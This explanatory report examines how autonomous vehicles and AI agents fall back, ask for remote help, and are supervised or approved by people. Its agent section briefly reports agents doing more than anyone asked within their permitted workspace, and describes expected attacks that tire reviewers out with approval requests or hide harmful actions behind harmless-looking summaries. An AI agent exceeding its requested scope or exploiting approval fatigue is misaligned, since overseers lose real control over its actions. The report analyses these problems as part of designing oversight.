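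Within days of that incident, another Serve robot collided with a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood. He said the robot had repeatedly cut him off. Serve said the robot had come "to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of way", according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). Both accounts could be true, because a robot that stops in front of a scooter still blocks its path.

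### When help is slow or cut off

The line of cars in Austin also contradicts the premise about help. Waymo's assistants resolved the problem, but someone at the scene of a mass shooting had to spend time contacting them.

Help is also harder to provide when many vehicles need it at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2025, a power cut in the city stranded driverless cars at traffic lights that had gone out.

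Brettin and colleagues consider a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain, where a remote operator guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can't help, and the car's own software can't be relied on to stop it safely there. They propose allowing remote operation only where a purpose-built system can still bring the vehicle to an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection. This would rule out some of the places where remote help is most useful.

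### A list of eleven incidents

Tandon and colleagues reviewed publicly documented incidents from 2022 to 2026. Their table has 11 entries, each labelled as a failure of perception, planning or control. Seven have two labels, so the counts below add up to more than 11.

| Label | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires |
| Planning | 6 | Cars waiting out a storm in Austin partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp |
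| Control | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped at once in North Beach |

The researchers assigned these labels from news reports, public hearings and official documents, so the labels are informed guesses about what went wrong inside the software. Although the table's title refers to stopping, four of the entries involve cars that moved when they should have stayed still, including one that drove away from police during a traffic stop.

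Five entries come from a single hearing in the California State Assembly. Some entries describe one event, while another covers repeated stops in traffic lanes across San Francisco. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the list is a small sample and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They say they aimed for a representative sample, but a list of cases that happened to attract attention can't provide one. The list shows several ways stopping goes wrong, but not how often, because nobody counted the stops that went well.

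### Lorries, legs and linked payments

A lorry that breaks down on a freeway is a hazard even on the hard shoulder, and American drivers normally set out reflective triangles to warn approaching traffic. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration has granted an exemption that lets operators of Level 4 lorries use cab-mounted warning beacons instead, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

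The head of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which publishes Land Line, called this a relaxation of safety standards. His members compete with driverless lorries, but his concern is reasonable. Triangles can be placed well behind the lorry, whereas a beacon on the cab has the whole trailer between it and the traffic coming up behind. A beacon also does little to protect a lorry that can't reach the shoulder. The issue will matter more if Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, meets its target of having 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

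Two-legged robots have a more basic problem, because they need power to stay upright. A factory arm with brakes on its joints stays in place when its power is cut, but a walking robot falls, perhaps onto the person who pressed the stop button. A robot carrying a suitcase downstairs would have to put the case down and sit or kneel before it switched off, which takes time, working motors and enough space. So it needs at least a controlled stop for most faults and an immediate one for when its own movement is the danger.

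A booking agent can do harm by stopping between two payments. Suppose a traveller needs a non-refundable flight and a hotel room that can be cancelled free of charge. If the agent buys the flight first and then stops because the hotel's website has changed, the traveller may be left with a flight and no room. If it books the room first and the flight falls through, it can cancel the room. The agent should therefore leave the payment that is hardest to reverse until last. When neither payment can be reversed, it should check that both the flight and the room are available and ask for approval of the whole purchase before paying for anything.

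### Stopping on average

Defenders of stopping can fairly reply that people are more likely to film its failures than to notice its successes. A car that stops just short of a child hidden behind a van doesn't make the news. Waymo's cars made about 160,000 stops for remote assistance in California last summer. Not all of these were minimal risk conditions, but the known blockages are few by comparison, even if many more went unreported.

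Stopping could well be the better default and still be a poor rule for some situations. In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 moments of serious uncertainty, ten of them in front of an emergency vehicle. Carrying on causes an average of 5 units of harm each time. Stopping causes 1 unit on an ordinary street but 50 in front of an emergency vehicle, where moving aside would cause 10.

| Policy | Total harm |
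|---|---|
| Always carry on | 5,000 |
| Always stop | 1,490 |
| Stop, but move aside for emergency vehicles | 1,090 |

Always stopping is far better than always carrying on, but a third of the harm it causes comes from 1% of the stops. The fleet gets the lower total only if its software can identify those ten moments, and Cruise's car shows what can happen when software misreads the scene and moves the car.

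The US regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers in July that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and that emergency scenes are not "edge cases". The letter gives no count or rate, and the agency had not opened a formal investigation into the issue by mid-July, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

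### What a better fallback needs

A self-driving car should look for a place to stop before it needs one. On a narrow street, it could continue to the next driveway instead of stopping beside parked cars. But if the car may have hit someone, it should stay where it is until a person has checked.

Companies can also keep cars away from an emergency. Austin expects them to close off an area of roughly 1,000 feet around a major scene. City staff told The Austin Chronicle that on the night of the shooting, the closure covered a much smaller area and took too long. Even a prompt closure wouldn't help with cars already inside, which still have to get out.

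Those cars have to recognise people with the authority to direct them. One experimental system that Tandon and colleagues cite correctly identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds. But its developers tested it in controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and it is unclear how well it would work in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is partly hidden. An Austin police lieutenant said in April 2026 that driverless cars were still following traffic lights more reliably than officers' directions.

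Tandon and colleagues suggest that the software should estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person making it has the authority to do so. Without the second estimate, anyone in a reflective jacket could send a car through a red light. But if the software is too cautious, the car will ignore a firefighter who has taken off her helmet.

People at the scene also need a way to move the machine themselves. The officer on Nueces Street could do it because Waymo's car had a steering wheel and police had a procedure for taking over. A Cybercab or a Zoox has no steering wheel, so an officer couldn't move it that way. The Austin Fire Department has told Zoox that there needs to be a way to get its vehicles off the road, according to Axios Austin.

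One solution would be a low-speed controller that plugs into the vehicle. A delivery robot might need only a lever that frees its wheels so that someone can push it aside. Any such control has to be simple enough for a paramedic to use at night, perhaps with no phone signal, but it must not let a thief drive the vehicle away.

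## Remote assistance: people who answer when the vehicle asks

Having a paramedic move a driverless car is a last resort. When the software can't decide what to do, it normally sends a question to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox wrote to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, to describe how they handle these questions. The letters contain a lot of practical detail, but the companies wrote them to reassure a critic.

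### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a lorry that has stopped in its lane. The car should wait if the lorry is queuing, but go round it if the driver is unloading. If the software can't determine which is happening, it sends a request for help. Nobody has been watching the car until now. Waymo's system passes the request to an available assistant from a shared pool, who must have passed a test for that kind of request.

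The assistant then has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene. Zoox gives its assistants the car's view of the street, the sound around it and the software's planned actions. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace, for instance by suggesting two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area.

A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's offices in America, and about 250 milliseconds between a car and its offices in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so most of the delay comes from the person looking, thinking and replying. Meanwhile, the software stays in control of the car and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. For example, if a lorry ahead drives off, the car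 can follow it.

Hans and Walter list four ways to answer: correcting what the software has perceived, planning a path with it, giving it points to drive through, and giving it a complete path. In this case the assistant could reply that the lorry is parked, or suggest a route around it.

The software checks a suggested route against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride into its path. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make space, the assistant suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. The assistant then returns to the pool of available assistants. If advice doesn't solve a Motional car's problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone out.

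### How far staff can go beyond advice

Waymo, Tesla and Aurora differ in whether a distant person can ever move the vehicle:

| Company | Ordinary help | Moving the vehicle from a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and suggestions | Impossible by design |
| Waymo | Answers and suggested paths | A US team can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Advice, changes of path, short low-speed nudges, unlocking doors, restarting systems | Direct control at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

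Waymo's tool is only for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. It moves the car at fixed steering angles, just far enough to leave the lane. As of February, nobody had used it outside training. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but this tool comes close because a person decides when the car moves, even though they can't steer it freely.

Only Waymo's Event Response Team can use the tool. Its members are senior staff in the US who also deal with collisions, police and towing. Human help is especially valuable after a crash, as was clear when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

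Tesla's staff may take control only after everything else has failed. Tesla wrote in one answer that they can do so at speeds up to 2 mph, and in another that the car must be stationary. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to arrive. The argument is particularly good for the Cybercab, because police can't drive it away themselves.

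Aurora argues that letting remote staff give only advice is more secure, because if they can't steer, brake or accelerate a lorry, neither can an intruder who breaks into the system. Aurora also wrote that a lorry should remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. The drawback of giving only advice is that a lorry that can't follow it has to wait for someone to reach it.

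### Senator Markey's inquiry

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, presents the results of an inquiry in which Markey sent 14 questions to each company on 3 February and his staff followed up on the answers. The companies supplied the information themselves, so the inquiry is better evidence of what they are willing to disclose than of how well their remote assistants perform.

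All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility also argued that they could be misleading because companies measure them differently. Nuro cited confidentiality, security and privacy, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

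Waymo's more substantial objection was that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives. This is partly right, because a car that asks for help early and then solves the problem itself would make many requests while depending on people very little. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions end with a person changing the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would have addressed the objection.

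The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant:

| Company | Typical one-way latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US offices | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Not published |
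| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Markey's office considers the longer delays a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A quarter of a second makes little difference to a stationary car when the assistant needs several seconds to answer, but it matters far more when someone is driving the car remotely. At 10 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and the delay applies twice, once to the video and once to the command to brake. Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets staff drive a car remotely, and it gave no latency figure.

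Several companies wrote that their cars pull over or stop if the connection fails. Markey's office takes this as an admission that the cars rely on their remote assistants, while Motional describes it as a precaution. The cars may well be able to stop safely without help but still need it to finish many trips, so the disagreement is partly about what "rely" means.

Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. About half of them work in two cities in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence, pass an English test and learn American road rules. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one. Motional also has a few assistants without a US licence, but only because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. The inquiry didn't compare the accuracy of assistants in the two countries, so it doesn't show whether having a US licence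 affects accuracy. Markey has since asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The companies all assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows a gap in that protection. The fullest account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

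At about 7.55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

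In the school bus violations of autumn 2025, the software gave too much priority to getting out of other vehicles' way, but this time the car stopped correctly and asked the right question. The NTSB hasn't explained why the assistant answered it wrong. Other cars passing may have misled the assistant, or the video may have been unclear.

The two other possibilities Markey's office raises, that the assistant had no US licence or saw an outdated picture, don't fit well. The assistant worked in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff overseas. The stop arms were still out when the car drove on, so a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have changed what the assistant saw.

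The software can compare a suggested path with its own sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It has much more difficulty checking a person's answer about something it was unsure of. Hans and Walter describe the person's input in remote assistance as replacing the car's perception while the rest of the software works as usual. If the person wrongly says that a bus has no active signals and the car accepts this, an empty lane beside the bus looks safe to drive in. The software is therefore better at catching bad advice about physical obstacles than about the meaning of a sign, signal or gesture.

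The car could treat the answer as evidence and combine it with its own estimate. As an illustration that isn't Waymo's design, suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "no", the odds that the signals are active are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.08$$

which is a chance of about 7.5%. That is probably too high to drive past a bus full of children when waiting costs a minute or so. The car could ask someone else, and a second "no" would bring the chance down to about 0.2% if the two people made mistakes independently. But two people looking at the same unclear video could easily make the same mistake, and asking twice doubles the work.

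One incident doesn't reveal how often assistants are wrong or how often the software catches their mistakes. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo said in November it had received no citations over school buses since March. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The Austin case supports him, since a test of the software alone would have shown the car stopping for the bus and asking for help.

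### Keeping assistants alert

The companies try to prevent such mistakes through training, testing and rest. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week, while Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours at their desks. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla also uses software to detect inattention.

Assistants start each request without having seen what led up to it, and they may feel pressure to be quick. Waymo judges its assistants on both speed and accuracy. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain before returning to work. That should encourage care, but it may also make assistants less willing to report their own errors. None of the seven companies gave Markey an error rate or a breakdown of response times, so it isn't possible to compare these policies by their results.

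### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty and 3,000 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. Because assistants only respond to requests, the number of requests they can handle is more informative than this ratio.

The fleet's four million miles a week come to about 23,800 an hour. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time, and assistants are busy 80% of the time. Each could then handle 96 requests an hour, and together they could handle

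$$70 \times 0.8 \times 120 = 6{,}720$$

requests an hour, or one for every 3.5 miles the fleet drives. This is a ceiling based on assumptions and not a measured rate. It changes a lot with the time per request, which Waymo doesn't publish:

| Time per request | Requests an hour | Most frequent rate the staff could handle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20,160 | One every 1.2 miles |
| 30 seconds | 6,720 | One every 3.5 miles |
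| 2 minutes | 1,680 | One every 14 miles |

The real rate is probably well below the ceiling. Some of the 70 belong to the Event Response Team and may spend much of their time on collisions and towing. Waymo also needs spare staff for busy evenings.

California's filings give a lower figure. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance there about once every 200 miles from July to September 2026. At that rate, the whole fleet in February would have made about 120 stops an hour. Even if each stop took an assistant five minutes, ten people could have handled them all. But the state defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes. If the filings use that definition, they leave out the brief questions that may make up most of the assistants' work.

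Even rare mistakes would add up if there were many requests. At the 30-second ceiling, a 1% error rate would produce 67 wrong answers an hour across the fleet. Some would be about school buses, though many would be harmless because assistants also check things like whether a cabin is clean.

### When many cars ask at once

These averages apply when requests arrive at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars needed help with the same problem at once. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

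In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic lights were out by noon, but that for hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Waymo told Markey a few weeks later that its software makes its own decisions while it waits for advice. But Waymo told the commission that at these junctions the cars waited until an assistant had dealt with the request. The assistant's answer worked less like advice and more like the confirmation a booking agent needs before it pays.

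Such a system can cope for hours and then back up, as an invented example shows. Suppose each car drives for a minute between dark junctions and asks for confirmation at every one, and 70 assistants take 30 seconds per answer, so together they can answer 140 questions a minute. With 210 evenly spaced cars, each car waits half a minute for its answer and moves on, and the assistants just keep up. With 420 cars, they still answer only 140 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer every three minutes and spends half of that time in the queue. Stationary cars also slow the traffic around them, which can create more situations that need help.

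Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently didn't lead to a long wait.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight during a blackout in the city, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. A city bus was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes it undercounted the incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency, but it accepts that the effects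 of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had delayed both answers on the hotline and help for its stuck cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

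The queue didn't cause all of the trouble. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car blocking the way to the burning substation at about 2.20 p.m., well before the surge. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks. If cars lost their connection, extra assistants couldn't have helped them, though Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if they treat each car separately.

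Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The thousands of successful crossings support his view, but the cars waited because Waymo had designed them to, so the software contributed too. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests.

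Those changes should help in the next blackout. An earthquake would raise different questions, about rubble, gas leaks and evacuation routes, and the cars might again all request help at once. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, brings in more of them or makes fewer robotaxis available. The company doesn't need to predict the cause of a surge for this to work, but it does need to act early. In San Francisco, reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because the cars still had to get off the streets. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to make companies rehearse them with local agencies when asked.

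## Constant supervision and step-by-step approval

A safety driver has to notice the car's mistakes without an alert, unlike a remote assistant, who waits until a car requests help. People who approve an agent's actions one by one have the opposite problem, because they get approval requests for every step, including the many that are fine.

### Why attention falls as a system improves

People who supervise a machine tend to watch it less closely the better it works. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulations of industrial plants. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites work from as early as 1982 showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

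Expectation is part of the reason. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two laboratory studies of people looking for hazards in very short clips of road scenes. In the first, by Wolfe and colleagues, half the clips contained a hazard, and viewers reached 80% accuracy after less than half a second of footage. In the second, by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The results suggest that people can overlook a hazard in plain view because they don't expect one, but nobody in these studies was supervising a car, so 57% isn't an estimate of what safety drivers miss.

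People also react more slowly just after they have looked away. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens made hazards appear as the driver's eyes returned to the road, about 2.5 seconds before a potential collision. After glances away of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average, and some crashed. These drivers were steering for themselves, so they had more reason to keep looking up than someone supervising an AI does.

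The same pattern appears on real roads. The NTSB cites a study by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers multitasked considerably more with a newer system that could steer for longer without help than with an older one from the same carmaker.

If supervisors pay less attention as software improves, much of the benefit can be lost. Suppose a car's driving system makes one dangerous mistake every 100 hours and its supervisor misses a tenth of these mistakes, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make the software ten times more reliable, but the supervisor relaxes and misses half of the mistakes. One now gets through every 2,000 hours, so the car is only twice as safe. The supervisor is still useful, because without one a mistake would get through every 1,000 hours.

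### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to supervise it.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed the software to brake at full force only if that could prevent a collision. The car hit her at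 39 mph.

That left the operator to prevent the crash, but her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she did so 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

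About 19 minutes earlier, the software had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At the crash site, she had to notice the danger herself, on a route she had completed 73 times with the software driving.

Uber had also removed several safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had started to put one operator in each car instead of two. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The car's original Volvo emergency braking system was off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its braking would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests also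 found that the system could avoid a dummy or greatly reduce the speed of impact.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second operator back and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Two hands-free Fords

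Drivers of ordinary cars now do a similar job without the three weeks of training that Uber gave its operator. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways if they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered.

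In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph on a lit, nearly empty freeway. The driver had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds, but he was looking at the navigation screen. Ford's monitoring camera recorded where he looked in the last five:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

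Ford's system issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count, so the system classified the San Antonio driver as attentive. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, expects a warning once short glances away add up to 10 seconds in any 30, and only a full two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, which would have exceeded that limit.

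An extra warning might not have saved anyone. The driver had already received two alerts in the last half-minute, the second eight seconds before the crash, and he was still mostly looking at the screen.

In Philadelphia, the Ford was going 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. The driver's estimated blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, and she was probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera on the steering column recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash. When investigators asked someone to look at a phone in the same position, the system classified that person as watching the road.

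The cars' other systems offered little protection. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the system might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake suddenly. Ford also told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current emergency braking to respond reliably to a stopped car in conditions like these. That left the driver as the main protection against a stopped car on an empty road at night, where drivers least expect one.

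The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, can tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road, and issues alerts soon enough to limit the time drivers spend looking away. It also wants cars to record more about how Level 2 systems are working and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and restrict a setting that allows speeds up to 20 mph over the limit. Finally, it asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines, including maximum speeds, for all manufacturers.

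The guidelines would also cover designs that keep drivers involved. The NTSB cites research on cars that yield more easily when the driver steers and keep to the centre of the lane less precisely. Drivers pay more attention in these cars because they can feel the imprecision. The design can't help with hands-free driving, and buyers may prefer a smoother car.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla launched its ride service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee as a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitors had a kill switch, TechSpot reports. In January 2026, Tesla began running "a few" cars without monitors, according to Claims Journal's article of the same title (2026).

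Very little is known about how often the monitors stepped in. As of March, Tesla hadn't disclosed the number, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026). Tesla also blacked out the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA until May, when it released all 17. Most of the crashes weren't the automated system's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

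Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that two of the crashes happened while an employee was driving the car remotely with a monitor inside. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help because the car wouldn't move. The remote operator took control, sped up, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reported a third crash under remote control, in Houston in July.

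Having two people involved didn't prevent the crashes in Austin. Each may have assumed the other was watching for obstacles, or the monitor may have realised too late what the remote operator was about to do.

Crash reports can't show how many crashes the monitors prevented, because when a monitor stops the car in time, there is no crash to report. The 17 crashes could have come from 20 dangerous moments or from 200. People outside Tesla could tell only if the company published how often monitors intervened and how many of those interventions were necessary.

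### What a confirmation step covers

A booking agent can wait for approval, so its user doesn't have to catch mistakes as they happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of check in Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents. With "user confirmation", a person approves a proposed action. With "return of control", the person can change the details or add information before the agent goes on. A traveller booking a flight could accept or refuse the ticket with the first, and correct the date with the second.

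Developers also have to decide what triggers a check. They can write code that always stops the agent before it pays, or they can let the model judge which actions are risky. A fixed rule is more dependable but covers only the cases the developer anticipated. A model can recognise unexpected risks, but it can also miss them. For example, it might press a button marked "hold my seat" without asking the traveller, because it mistook a charge to the card for a free reservation.

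Checking each action can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action a person is approving may not contain the information they need. For example, a traveller who allows purchases of up to £200 might approve five extras at £190 each and notice only later that the trip is £950 over budget. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more there than anyone had asked.

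### Approving without reading

Long before AI agents, researchers found that few people paid attention to the permission screens shown when they install an app. People also tend to accept a consent box that looks like ones they have seen before. Agents can produce far more of these requests. Users get into the habit of approving them, and the check stops working. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, both describe this approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation steps.

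Some of the best evidence comes from agents that work with people's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. It might show a command to run a set-up script but not what the script would do to the user's files. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often people approve without reading when nothing goes wrong.

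Attackers can exploit the habit too. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

A long record of approvals is also not good evidence that a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. A system that learned from such a record to stop asking could therefore act alone on tasks the user never meant to delegate.

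Anthropic has found that experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. They may have learned which moments need their attention. But they have also moved from approving actions to watching the agent, which brings back the problem of staying attentive.

### Twenty approvals or two

This invented example shows what asking fewer questions can gain and lose. An agent books a trip and might make three kinds of mistake. One version asks for approval 20 times, including before each search, form and click that matters. The traveller soon tires and reads only 30% of the prompts properly. The other asks twice: once before accepting non-refundable terms, with the dates and airports set out, and once before payment, with the full price. The traveller reads 90% of these properly. In this example, reading the right prompt always reveals the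 mistake.

| Mistake | Chance per trip | Cost | Average loss with no approvals | With 20 approvals | With two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket for the wrong date | 4% | £400 | £16.00 | £11.20 | £1.60 |
| Unexpected fees in the final price | 10% | £50 | £5.00 | £3.50 | £0.50 |
| Passport number sent to the wrong website | 0.5% | £1,000 | £5.00 | £3.50 | £5.00 |
| Total | | | £26.00 | £18.20 | £7.10 |

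Two well-placed approvals prevent far more loss than 20, and they interrupt the traveller a tenth as often. But they don't protect the passport number, because the agent sends it before asking for either approval. Adding a third approval before the agent shares personal documents would reduce the total to £2.60, as long as the traveller still read 90% of the prompts.

The result depends on how carefully people read the prompts. Someone who read more than about 73% of the 20 prompts would lose less with 20 prompts than with two. A company's travel clerk, whose job is to check bookings, may be more likely to read that many than a tired parent booking a holiday.

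People can also reduce the number of questions by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules that people without a software background write in plain language. The rules cover consequences such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information, and each can allow an action, block it or require the agent to ask. A cautious user who chooses "ask" for everything will still get 20 prompts.

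### Does the person prevent harm or just take the blame?

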